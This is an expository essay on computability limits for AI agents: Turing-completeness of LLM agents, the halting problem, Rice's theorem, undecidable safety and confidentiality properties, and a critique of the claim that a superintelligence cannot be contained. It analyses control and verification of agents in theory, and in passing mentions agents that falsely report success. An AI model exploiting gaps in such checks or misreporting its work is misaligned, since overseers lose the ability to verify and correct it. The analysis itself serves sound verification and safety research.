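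| Qiao and colleagues | Finds and replaces a short piece of the memory | Checks for halting, applies one rule of the machine | 2 |
| Agent that runs code | Everything, once the program exists | Writes or starts the program | None |

In the first three constructions, a lookup table could replace the model. For the 2023 agent, a table with 29 rows would be enough to keep the system universal. The result therefore shows that Flan-U-PaLM can reliably do the job of a very small table if someone writes the prompts carefully, but it isn't evidence that the model is intelligent.

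The harness also needs a control to choose the next instruction. Without one, the dictionary in the 2023 construction does nothing. Schuurmans limited the harness to simple pattern matching and adding or subtracting 1 so that it couldn't run the computation by itself. An agent that can run Python has no such limit, so it is trivially universal because Python is universal.

How the work is divided between the model and the rest of the agent matters for claims about the model, but not for the equivalence, which is about the whole agent. The 2024 construction is therefore better evidence of what a language model can work out by itself than an agent with a code interpreter is.

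### Does step-by-step work help real models?

Qiao and colleagues also tested agents built on existing models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, 100 for each of 13 lengths between 1 and 30 operators. A single model had to answer in one response. The agent kept the expression in its memory and worked through it one operator at a time. For 15/5 + 19/3, one model call chose the first division, a second calculated 3, and a tool put the 3 back into the expression. After two more rounds, the memory held the answer, 28/3. The tools did no arithmetic and never chose an operator.

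GLM4.5-air got 72.92% of the answers right as a single model and 83.38% as an agent. The agent's advantage was largest for long expressions. With 30 operators, the agent scored higher than the single model by 35 percentage points with GLM4.5-air, 23 with Llama3.1-8B and 18 with Qwen3-8B. The agent sometimes did worse on short expressions, because each extra call can introduce a mistake.

| GLM4.5-air | Single model | Agent |
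|---|---|---|
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Answers cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |
| Total errors | 352 | 216 |

The comparison gives the agent a larger token budget as well as a memory. The single model could write at most 1,024 tokens, while the agent could write 512 per call, or 30,720 over two calls for each of 30 operators. Few of the single model's answers were cut off or badly formatted, so the limit probably didn't cause most of its errors directly. But a run with equal budgets would have separated the effect of the memory from that of extra reasoning.

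In the experiment, splitting a long calculation into short steps made these models less likely to make errors. The experiment can't test Turing-completeness, because an expression with 30 operators fits easily into a context window.

### Errors add up

An obvious objection is that language models, unlike Turing machines, make mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 99.99%, independently of the others. The probability that it gets 10,000 steps in a row right is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. For 100,000 steps, it is about 0.005%. A single wrong symbol can ruin the rest of the computation, since the agent writes it to memory and later reads it back as if it were correct.

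The agents in the arithmetic experiment were much less accurate than that. The 1,300 expressions contain 14,100 operators, which would take 28,200 calls. GLM4.5-air failed on 216 expressions, or roughly one fatal error for every 130 calls. That is an accuracy of about 99.2% per call, and at that rate an agent would have practically no chance of completing 10,000 calls without an error. Newer models are more accurate, but any fixed error rate above zero makes a long enough run almost certain to fail.

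However, the calculation assumes that errors occur at random, which is not the case in Schuurmans's construction. With greedy decoding, the model gives the same answer to the same prompt, and all 29 answers are correct, so the probability of an error is zero at every step. This holds only if the server runs the model identically each time, which a developer would have to ensure.

If errors occur at random, the agent can repeat each step and take a majority vote. With three independent calls at 99.99% accuracy, the majority is wrong about three times in 100 million. This raises the chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error from 37% to about 99.97%. For a run with no fixed length, the agent can keep the total risk below any chosen limit by increasing the number of votes per step, which has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

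Voting doesn't help against a mistake that the model makes every time, such as misreading a certain kind of condition, because all three votes will be wrong. In the constructions above, someone can find such mistakes by trying every prompt. But an agent doing ordinary work gets prompts that contain web pages, error messages and its own earlier notes, and nobody can try all of those in advance.

So the objection doesn't refute the equivalence, but it does mean we can't conclude, as people often do, that an agent will carry out a long computation correctly just because an agent of its kind could.

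### What an agent can be set up to do

Turing-completeness means that for every computable function, some arrangement of prompts, memory and harness computes it. Cui and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle whether a model can learn the right procedure or use it reliably. Qiao and colleagues choose their transformers' weights by hand, and their proof doesn't show that training would find them. Flan-U-PaLM simulated a universal machine with one set of prompts but did not reliably follow "if … otherwise" instructions written in another form.

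A coding assistant that can run programs and edit files meets the conditions without any special prompts, except that its disk and running time are limited. Someone could ask it to run a Turing machine simulator with the tape in a file, and the interpreter would carry out the steps without errors. In ordinary use, the same assistant might read a few files, change ten lines, run the tests and stop. Its users may be able to predict this behavior quite well, even though the assistant belongs to a Turing-complete class.

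But the assistant can go from one kind of work to the other without a new model or harness, if it gets a different request or decides to run a program in a file. A chatbot that keeps only a summary of the conversation can't make this change, however good its model is. To find out whether an agent can, a developer has to examine its harness, including every tool that lets it store text or run code.

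## Why can no procedure tell whether every such agent will halt?

When agents can run any program, no checker can correctly predict for every agent and every starting memory whether the run will end, because we could use any proposed checker to build an agent that it gets wrong. We may still be able to tell whether a particular run will end.

### An agent that does the opposite

An agent halts when its control enters the halting state and it performs the action "stop". As in the first simulation, we give every agent the single observation "tick", so that the proof doesn't depend on the world. An agent's table is finite, so we can write it out as text and use that text as an agent's starting memory.

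Suppose someone has a checker that is always right and always finishes. Given an agent's description and a starting memory, it answers either "halts" or "runs forever". We use it to build an agent G, which starts with some text d in its memory and does the following:

1. It makes a second copy of d.
2. It runs the checker on the agent that d describes, with d as that agent's starting memory.
3. If the answer is "halts", it moves right forever. If the answer is "runs forever", it stops.

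We can build G because the checker is an algorithm. Some Turing machine can carry out all three steps, and the simulation in the second section turns that machine into an agent.

Let g be the description of G, and start G with g in its memory. In step 2, G runs the checker on itself with this same starting memory. If the checker returns "halts", G moves right forever. If it returns "runs forever", G stops. The checker always returns one of these answers, and both are wrong, so no such checker exists.

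A developer can't avoid this by keeping the checker secret, because the theorem implies that the checker fails on some possible agent, whether or not anyone has built that agent.

A weaker checker might never give a wrong answer but sometimes run forever. When G runs this checker on itself, either answer would be wrong, so the checker runs forever and G never gets past step 2. We can conclude that G never halts, although the checker never outputs that answer. We could add this case to the checker by hand, but the new checker would run forever on its own version of G. This reasoning also assumes that the checker is never wrong, which may be hard to establish for a complicated one.

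*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses a similar construction to show that if a checker's rulebook is n bits long and never approves an unsafe program, it fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. A longer rulebook can cover more safe programs, but never all of them.

### From machines to agents

The proof above requires an agent that can run the checker, which is hard to picture for some agents, such as the robot that moves two stones along a corridor. A reduction from the halting problem for Turing machines avoids repeating the proof for each kind of agent.

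The same proof, with "machine" in place of "agent", shows that no algorithm decides halting for Turing machines. To transfer this result to agents, we use the first construction in the second section, which translates each machine M and input w into an agent and a starting memory. It adds "tick" and an action to each entry in M's table and puts w in the store. The resulting agent halts if and only if M halts on w. If we had a checker for agents, we could therefore check any machine by translating it into an agent and checking that agent. Since no checker for machines exists, no checker for agents does either. The same argument works for the robot, but the translation is longer because it has to turn the machine into a two-counter program and the input into the positions of the stones.

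The translation must be computable. Without this requirement, we could translate every machine that halts on its input into an agent that stops at once, and every other machine into an agent that moves right forever. This would preserve the answer, and the two agents are easy to tell apart, but we would already need to know which machines halt to carry out the translation. The actual translation is computable because it only rewrites a table and never has to run M.

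Halting is no harder to decide for agents than for Turing machines. The reverse simulation turns an agent and its starting memory into a three-tape machine that halts if and only if the agent does, so an oracle for the machines' halting problem would also decide the agents'. An agent may learn, plan or write its own programs, but these abilities don't make the problem harder as long as its decision rule and its world are computable. A world that contains an oracle can make the problem harder, as we saw earlier.

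### What waiting can show

Running an agent can confirm that it halts but not that it never will, which Pérez-Acle compares to waiting for a kettle to boil.

No method can confirm every case in which an agent never halts. If one could, we could run it alongside the agent, alternating one step of each. Eventually, either the agent would halt or the method would confirm that it never will. We could then always find out whether an agent halts, which the halting theorem rules out.

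We can still confirm non-halting in many cases. If an agent that receives only "tick" returns to an earlier configuration, it will repeat the same steps forever. An agent that moves right over blank cells without changing state will also never halt, even though its position keeps changing. Existing programs recognize many such patterns, but any algorithm that never wrongly labels an agent as non-halting will miss some agents that never halt.

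This also means that no algorithm can calculate a safe timeout for every agent, meaning a number of turns after which the agent will never halt if it is still running. With such an algorithm, we could decide whether any agent halts by running it for that many turns. Any computable timeout rule will therefore stop some agents that would have finished.

### One agent, many memories

The theorem holds even for a single agent. A universal agent has a fixed control and runs whatever program is in its memory, so we can translate any machine and input into a starting memory for this one agent. No algorithm can decide which of its starting memories make it halt. The agent that Schuurmans built from Flan-U-PaLM is an example. Its model and 29 prompts never change, and we can check every prompt, but that isn't enough to determine which starting memories will make it halt.

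Whether a single agent halts from a single starting memory, however, is trivially decidable, like any single yes-or-no question, even if nobody knows the answer.

Finding out whether an agent will halt can be as hard as any problem in mathematics. Consider an agent that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It continues past 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, so a proof that the agent never halts would also prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle uses a version of this program that performs a forbidden action instead of stopping. It passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

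### The longest runs of small machines

Both G and the Goldbach agent were designed deliberately. Pérez-Acle concluded from simulations of 2.2 million random programs that adversarial programs, rather than typical ones, are the obstacle to checking. We can test how far this holds for small machines by examining every one.

*BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, defines the busy beaver number BB(n) as the largest number of steps that an n-state machine with the symbols 0 and 1 can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. If we know BB(n), we can tell whether any n-state machine halts on that tape by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine that hasn't halted by then never will. Therefore, no algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n.

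| States | BB(n) | Year of proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | trivial |
| 2 | 6 | 1963 |
| 3 | 21 | 1963 |
| 4 | 107 | 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 2024 |
| 6 | unknown | |

A five-state machine has ten table entries. Each entry either halts or specifies one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of five next states. That makes 21 options per entry, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, five-state machines. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that no halting five-state machine runs longer took another 35 years, because it required showing that every machine still running after that many steps runs forever.

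The online collaboration bbchallenge completed the proof in 2024 and checked it with the proof checker Rocq. In July 2026 contributors translated it into Lean, another proof checker. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude to translate everything except the arguments for two machines, Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, and translations of those followed within eleven days. Halting is now easy to decide for any five-state machine that starts on a blank tape. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns infinitely many cases.

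### Six states

About 60 quadrillion (25¹²) machines have six states. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 as still undecided, or 608 if equivalent machines count as one. It also gave an informal count of 998. Even allowing for the many duplicates among the 60 quadrillion, undecided machines are very rare, which supports Pérez-Acle's conclusion. AI systems have helped settle many of the most recent cases.

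All the remaining machines have run for at least 10 trillion steps without halting. This tells us little, because the longest known halting run is incomparably longer. The contributor mxdys found it in June 2025, and its length is more than

10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10

Here 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10), a tower of three tens, and the expression is evaluated from the right. The run's length is therefore a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens. The height of that second tower is a third tower, about eight tens high. Such a number is physically impossible to write out in standard notation (Quanta Magazine, *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*, 2025).

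One of the hardest undecided machines is Antihydra, which researchers identified in June 2024. In effect, it starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. It adds 2 to the counter if the number is even and subtracts 1 if the number is odd. It then multiplies the number by 3/2, rounds down and repeats. It halts if the counter ever falls below zero.

| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 |
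|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

If even and odd numbers are about equally common, the counter rises by half a unit per round on average, and it becomes less and less likely to fall below zero. BusyBeaverWiki therefore classes Antihydra as "probviously" (a blend of "probably" and "obviously") non-halting. However, the numbers aren't random, and a proof has to rule out an excess of odd ones large enough to bring the counter below zero. The problem resembles the Collatz problem of whether repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1.

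Similar probabilistic arguments suggest that some of the other hard machines do halt, after an enormous number of steps. For one machine, the estimated chance of halting is 2/5. These machines turned up in a search through every possible table with six states, and nobody designed them to defeat a checker.

### A machine that set theory can't settle

Mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF, or ZFC with the axiom of choice). But for some machines, these axioms can't settle whether the machine halts. As of early November 2026, the smallest known example had 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October, and a proof formalized in Rocq with Claude's help verifies it. The machine uses two symbols, so its table has only 430 entries.

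In its basic design, such a machine goes through all possible proofs in ZF one by one and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, no such proof exists and the machine runs forever. To prove that it runs forever, ZF would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZF is consistent. ZF can't prove that the machine halts either, assuming that ZF proves only true statements about halting. Adding the axiom of choice doesn't change which machines the theory can prove run forever.

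The machine still either halts or runs forever. Anyone who accepts that ZF is consistent should also accept that the machine never halts, and a stronger set of axioms can prove it. But there are other machines whose halting the stronger axioms can't settle. BusyBeaverWiki lists one with 493 states for ZFC plus an axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

Every theory whose proofs an algorithm can check has this limit, if what it proves about halting is true. Otherwise we could decide whether any machine halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never halts, since one of the two would always succeed. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine much like G that searches a theory's theorems for the statement that the machine itself never halts, and halts if it finds it. If the theory is sound, the statement is true but the theory can't prove it. A checker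 that relies on proofs from fixed axioms has the same limit, even if a very capable AI system searches for the proofs.

The first explicit machine for which ZFC can't settle whether it halts, published by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson in 2016, had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record for the fewest states was 432. Four new records followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, with 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. The 254-state and 230-state machines were found using ChatGPT. Part of the reduction comes from choosing simpler axioms. theHigherGeometer (2026) observed on the social network Mathstodon that the 230-state machine uses a theory that is consistent exactly if ZFC is, but seems to need only one axiom schema, a template for generating axioms.

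The proof for five states can be carried out in ZF, so the smallest machine whose halting ZF can't settle has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough. These figures assume that the machine starts on a blank tape. If the tape may contain a program, the 15-state universal machine from the previous section can run the 215-state one, and ZF can't settle whether that run halts either.

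### Stopping, finishing and answering

For an agent meant to run indefinitely, such as an email assistant, halting may be a fault. Its owner hopes that it will never halt, but nobody can confirm this in general. The owner may care more about whether it finishes its tasks or answers its requests.

In the October paper, Koohestani and colleagues use an agent's final configurations to represent task completion, goal achievement or successful termination. They add that reaching one means only that execution has ended, not that the agent succeeded. An agent that gives up or wrongly reports success has therefore also halted.

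An agent can also finish a task and carry on with the next one. Suppose it performs the action "done" whenever it finishes a task. We can alter it so that it halts the first time it performs "done" and never halts for any other reason. The original agent will then perform "done" at some point if and only if the altered agent halts. Whether the agent will answer a particular request is the same kind of question. In both cases, if the agent will eventually act, we can confirm it by waiting, but no procedure can identify every case in which it never will.

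Deciding whether an agent answers *every* request is harder, because no general method can confirm either that it does or that it doesn't. Pérez-Acle proves this for programs that must eventually give a valid answer on every input. Two simple agents show why. Let M be any Turing machine with a fixed input.

- The first agent responds to request number n by simulating M for n steps. If M has halted by then, the agent goes into an endless loop, and otherwise it answers. It answers every request exactly if M never halts, so confirming that it always answers would confirm that M never halts.
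- The second agent simulates M until it halts before answering any request. It leaves a request unanswered exactly if M never halts, so confirming that it fails to answer would also confirm that M never halts.

An owner might also want to know whether an agent will eventually go silent without stopping. Aaronson's *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* considers machines that beep whenever they enter a certain state. BBB(n) is the latest step at which any n-state machine beeps for the last time, excluding machines that beep forever. BBB(n) grows too fast for even a machine with an oracle for ordinary busy beaver numbers to compute.

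With an oracle for halting, we could find out after each beep whether there will be another, by asking whether an altered machine that stops only at the next beep will halt. We would learn if the machine had given its last beep, but if it beeps forever, the oracle would only confirm each time that another beep is coming, and we would never find out that the beeps have no end.

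## Which safety properties become undecidable?

An owner usually cares more about what an agent does than whether it halts. Suppose the owner forbids one action, such as deleting a certain file, and calls an agent safe if it never performs that action. No algorithm can decide which agents are safe, because an agent can simulate any Turing machine and delete the file if and only if that machine halts.

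### From halting to harm

Take any Turing machine M and input w, and build an agent that does the following:

1. It simulates M on w in its store, performing only the action "wait".
2. If the simulation halts, it deletes the file.

This agent is safe exactly when M never halts on w. The translation is computable because it only adds a last step to the agent that simulates M. A checker that correctly classified every agent as safe or unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this reduction with an operation that harms humans as the last step, and Pérez-Acle builds on it.

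Neither an unpredictable world nor the vagueness of "harm" causes the difficulty, because the agent receives only "tick" and the rule forbids one named action. But the simulation itself must not break the rule. If the rule were "never store a customer's password", the agent would have to encode M's tape so that no password could appear there by accident.

Unsafe agents are recognizable, because we can run an agent and wait for it to delete the file, but safe agents are not recognizable. An algorithm that confirmed every safe agent would also let us confirm every machine that never halts, which we showed in the previous section is impossible.

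### The Goldbach agent

Suppose the Goldbach agent from the previous section deletes the file, instead of stopping, if it finds an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. It is then safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle notes that there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The conjecture is open as of early December 2026, so nobody knows whether this agent is safe.

We do know the answer for some very similar agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of the conjecture, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, 2026). In this version, every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 20 = 8 + 12 qualifies, because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 have three prime factors each. An agent that deletes the file if it finds a counterexample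 to this version is therefore safe, although its program differs from the Goldbach agent's in only one test.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, gives another example. It is equivalent to the statement that, for every whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most

H + e^H × ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. Until recently, nobody knew whether an agent that deletes the file when a divisor sum first exceeds its limit was safe. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. The agent hasn't changed, but we now know that it is safe.

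Pérez-Acle also suggests using the Collatz conjecture, but that doesn't work in the same way. Suppose an agent follows the Collatz sequence from each starting number in turn and deletes the file if it finds a sequence that never reaches 1. It could detect a sequence that loops, but it would follow one that grew forever without ever deleting the file. The agent could therefore be safe even if the conjecture were false. The Goldbach agent avoids this problem because it can check each even number in finite time.

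A computer-checked proof could show that the Goldbach agent is safe, but only if it proved the right statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of the conjecture in Lean. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0. If we require primes p and q with p + q − N = 0, instead of p + q = N, then 3 and 3 work for every even N from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six of the checks that Karazoupis ran, but it doesn't show whether the Goldbach agent is safe.

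### Rice's theorem

The same reduction works for many properties besides whether an agent deletes files. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1953, and we need two definitions to state it.

An agent's behaviour is the sequence of visible actions it performs on each input, ignoring "wait" and the time between actions. A property is a property of behaviour if any two agents that behave identically both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one agent has it and at least one doesn't.

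**Rice's theorem: No algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour.**

To prove this, let Z be an agent that waits forever on every input. We can assume that Z lacks the property, because otherwise we can use the opposite property, which is equally hard to decide. Since the property is non-trivial, some agent Q has it. For any machine M and input w, we build an agent R that does the following on input x:

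1. It sets x aside and silently simulates M on w.
2. If the simulation halts, it runs Q on x.

If M never halts on w, R behaves like Z and lacks the property. If M halts on w, R behaves like Q and has it. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide halting.

For example, suppose the property is "answers every addition problem correctly". Z lacks the property because it never answers, and Q can be a calculator. R is then a calculator that starts adding only after M halts, and no algorithm can decide for every M whether that will happen.

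Rice's original theorem concerns the functions that programs compute. Pérez-Acle proves this version for visible behaviour, and also proves the stronger result that the set of agents on the same side as Z isn't even recognizable. For a prohibition, these are the safe agents, because Z does nothing and so never breaks the rule.

### What Rice's theorem doesn't cover

Rice's theorem applies only to non-trivial properties of a Turing machine's behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues state it too broadly, as if it applied to every non-trivial property of the machine. Whether an agent has at most 100 control states is a non-trivial property, for example, but we can decide it by counting the states.

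The theorem also doesn't cover properties that depend on timing. The proof fails for a property like "answers this request within ten turns" because R takes longer to answer than Q. We can decide that property by running the agent for ten turns.

A structural property of an agent can guarantee a behavioural one. If "delete" doesn't appear in an agent's table of actions, the agent will never perform it, whatever program is in its store. We can check this by reading the table, without working out what the agent will do. This limits the argument of Gumbau Mezquita (2026), who accepts in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that structural properties are decidable but argues that safety concerns what a system does, not its source code.

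This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the check doesn't identify every safe agent. For instance, it rejects the Goldbach agent, which may well be safe. The check also has to cover every way of deleting the file. An agent with no "delete" action may still be able to run a command that deletes it.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defines a trait as any set of Turing machines and distinguishes semantic traits from syntactic ones. A trait is semantic if, whenever it contains a machine, it also contains every other machine that computes the same function. Otherwise it is syntactic. Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, but a syntactic trait may be decidable or undecidable.

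Some syntactic properties are also undecidable, such as "has an even number of states and never deletes the file". If an agent has an odd number of states, we can add an unused one without changing what the agent does. An algorithm that decided this property could therefore decide whether any agent ever deletes the file, which is undecidable.

Fox's example of an undecidable syntactic trait is "has n states and halts on every input", for a fixed n. The proof has a gap because it assumes that if each n has its own algorithm, a single algorithm works for all n. If the tape alphabet is also fixed, there are only finitely many machines with n states. A finite list of the right answers therefore exists, even if nobody knows it, so the trait is decidable for that n.

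Fox also proves that some traits are undecidable even though they aren't purely semantic. Suppose a trait contains every machine that computes a certain function, and only finitely many of its members have an equivalent machine outside the trait. If an algorithm could decide the trait, we could use a list of those exceptions to exclude them and decide the semantic part, which consists of the members whose equivalents are all in the trait. Rice's theorem rules this out.

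### Prohibitions, replies and secrets

A safety property is a requirement that something never happens, so a finite trace is enough to show a violation. The trace "open, delete" breaks a rule against deleting, and nothing the agent does later can change that. A liveness property is a requirement that something eventually happens. No finite trace can show a violation, because after "request, wait, wait, wait" the reply may still come. Some requirements combine the two, such as answering a request exactly once, which an agent can violate by answering twice or by never answering.

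These definitions are about traces, but a checker has to judge an agent from its description. Theorem 1 of Pérez-Acle covers three requirements and, for each, whether an algorithm can confirm every violation and whether one can confirm every case of compliance. We have already seen that, for a prohibition, an algorithm can confirm every violation but not every case of compliance.

Both answers are no for the requirement that an agent eventually answer every request. The previous section proved this with one agent that answers until M halts and another that answers only after M halts. For a more natural example, suppose an agent answers request n once the Collatz sequence starting from n reaches 1. It answers every request if and only if the Collatz conjecture is true, and no single answer or delay is enough to show whether it does.

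The third requirement is confidentiality. Suppose an agent holds a secret bit and publishes a list of values. It keeps the secret if the complete list is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1. The reader sees the values in order, but not when the agent published them or whether a silent agent has halted.

Two agents show that neither the set of agents that leak their secret nor the set of agents that don't is recognizable. Agent U simulates a Turing machine M and publishes its secret if M halts. Agent V publishes 0 immediately if its secret is 0. If its secret is 1, it simulates M and publishes 0 only if M halts.

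| Agent | M | Published if the secret is 0 | Published if the secret is 1 | Keeps the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | never halts | nothing | nothing | Yes |
| U | halts | 0 | 1 | No |
| V | never halts | 0 | nothing | No |
| V | halts | 0 | 0 | Yes |

U keeps its secret exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that could confirm every agent that keeps its secret could also confirm every case of non-halting. The same is true of an algorithm that could confirm every leak, because V leaks exactly when M never halts. No algorithm can confirm every case of non-halting, so neither algorithm exists.

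No algorithm can confirm every leak, because a value missing from one version's output may only be late. If the reader has a clock, a late value is itself a leak. We can then run both versions of the agent side by side and compare what they have published after each step, so leaks become recognizable. Attackers often have clocks, so an owner may want this stricter definition.

Confidentiality without a clock and eventual response are also harder to decide than a prohibition. An oracle for the halting problem could decide whether an agent ever deletes the file, because we could alter the agent to halt only when it deletes the file and then use the oracle to check whether it halts. Pérez-Acle proves that this oracle can't decide the other two requirements. They need a stronger oracle that decides halting for machines that can use a halting oracle.

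Part of the proof reduces the question of whether an agent answers every request to the question of whether an agent's public output depends on its secret. Given any agent A, we build a new agent that publishes zeros forever if its secret is 0. If its secret is 1, it privately gives A each possible request in turn and publishes a zero after each answer, so the zeros stop if A never answers some request. The new agent's public output is therefore the same for both secrets exactly when A answers every request.

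### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2 explains why these requirements differ. A record gives a finite list of visible actions for each of finitely many inputs. An agent matches a record if its behaviour on each of those inputs begins with the listed actions. The theorem states that a property of behaviour is recognizable exactly when an algorithm can list records such that an agent has the property if and only if it matches at least one of them.

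If such a list exists, we can recognize the property by running the agent on more and more inputs and comparing the results with more and more records. For example, to recognize the agents that delete the file on some input, we list all the records that contain a deletion.

First, if a property is recognizable, an agent can't lose it by doing more. Suppose agent A has the property, and agent B, which does everything A does and then more, lacks it. We can build an agent that acts like A while silently simulating M, and continues like B if M halts. This agent has the property exactly when M never halts, so the property isn't recognizable. No program can therefore confirm every safe agent, since A could do nothing and B could delete the file. Nor can a program confirm every leak. An agent that publishes a 1 only when its secret is 1 leaks the secret, but it would stop leaking if it also published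 a 1 when its secret was 0.

Second, a finite part of the agent's behaviour must be enough to give it the property. Suppose A has the property, but no agent that shows only a finite part of A's behaviour does. We build an agent that, on input n, runs M for n steps, then acts like A if M has not halted and stays silent if it has. If M halts, this agent acts on only finitely many inputs, so it too has the property exactly when M never halts. We therefore cannot confirm that an agent answers every request, because a finite record contains only finitely many answers.

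An algorithm must also be able to list the records. Consider the property "answers at least one request i for which the i-th Turing machine never halts on a blank tape". One such answer gives an agent this property, and answering more requests can't take it away. But listing the right records would require identifying the machines that never halt on a blank tape, which no algorithm can do.

The theorem is useful for writing requirements. "On input 1, the agent calls the audit tool before it writes to the database" is recognizable if the agent must actually make the call. "The agent never writes before calling the audit tool" is not recognizable, because an agent that does nothing satisfies it. Requiring the call on every input isn't recognizable either, since there are infinitely many inputs.

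| Requirement | Can an algorithm confirm every violation? | Can an algorithm confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete the file | Yes | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Keep the secret from a reader without a clock | No | No |
| Keep the secret from a reader with a clock | Yes | No |
| Call the audit tool at least once on input 1 | No | Yes |

### Access rights as a tape

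A safety question can be undecidable even if nobody writes anything that looks like a program. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a table of access rights. It has a row for each user or process and a column for each file, user or process, and each cell lists the row's rights over the column. If Sam creates a file called Code and lets Joe run it, the table gains a column for Code, with "own" in Sam's row and "execute" in Joe's.

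Users change the table with a fixed set of commands. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, rows or columns. It contains no loops or branches. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can leak a given right, that is, put it in a cell that didn't have it before.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every such system, because the table can act as the tape of a Turing machine. The idea is to let each process stand for a tape cell and to store the symbol as a "right" that the process has over itself. A right called "next" links each process to its right-hand neighbour, and the control state is an extra right at the head's position. The number 1011 from the earlier example of adding one then looks like this:

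| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | next | | |
| b | | 0 | next | |
| c | | | 1 | next |
| d | | | | 1, carry |

The machine's rule for "carry" on a 1 is to write 0 and go left. As a command for processes x and y, it becomes:

- If x has "next" over y, and y has both "carry" and "1" over itself,
- then replace y's "carry" and "1" with "0", and give x "carry" over itself.

Only x = c and y = d meet the conditions, so the command carries out exactly one step of the machine. When the head moves off the end of the tape, another command creates a new process and links it to the previous one. The table does not contain the right "halt" at the start, so that right leaks exactly when the machine halts.

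Harrison and colleagues also showed that safety is decidable when every command makes only one change. A command can then create a process but can't link it to an existing one in the same step. All new processes start with no rights, so no condition can distinguish between them. Commands also can't check that a right is absent, so a single new process can stand in for all the new ones. This limits how many steps a search for a leak has to consider. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected the original proof, which wrongly assumed that removing rights never matters.

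Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that the decidable case is too restrictive for most real systems. Even Sam's command to create a file makes two changes, adding a column and then giving Sam ownership.

They also point out that their theorem does not rule out proving a particular system safe, and compare this to work on programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, meaning that it allows two readings of the same text. But language designers have a test that only unambiguous grammars pass, and most programming languages have a grammar that passes it.

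### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the halting-to-harm reduction. They consider a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human, and argue that containing it is impossible in principle. They define containment as a control strategy that stops a program R on input D if it would harm humans and lets it run otherwise. They make three assumptions:

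- R can simulate a universal Turing machine.
- D can be any input that a universal machine could receive.
- R's programming language has an explicit operation that harms humans.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" correctly states that no algorithm can decide, for every program R and input D, whether R will harm humans. But its definition of containment requires a control strategy that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out a strategy that approves only programs without the harmful operation. This strategy would prevent the operation, but it doesn't count as containment because it also stops some harmless programs.

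A superintelligence can meet all three assumptions and still be predictable. Suppose R runs any program it receives but skips the harmful operation wherever it occurs. R meets the assumptions because it can still simulate a universal machine and its language still contains the operation. Yet we can prove from its design that it never performs the operation on any input.

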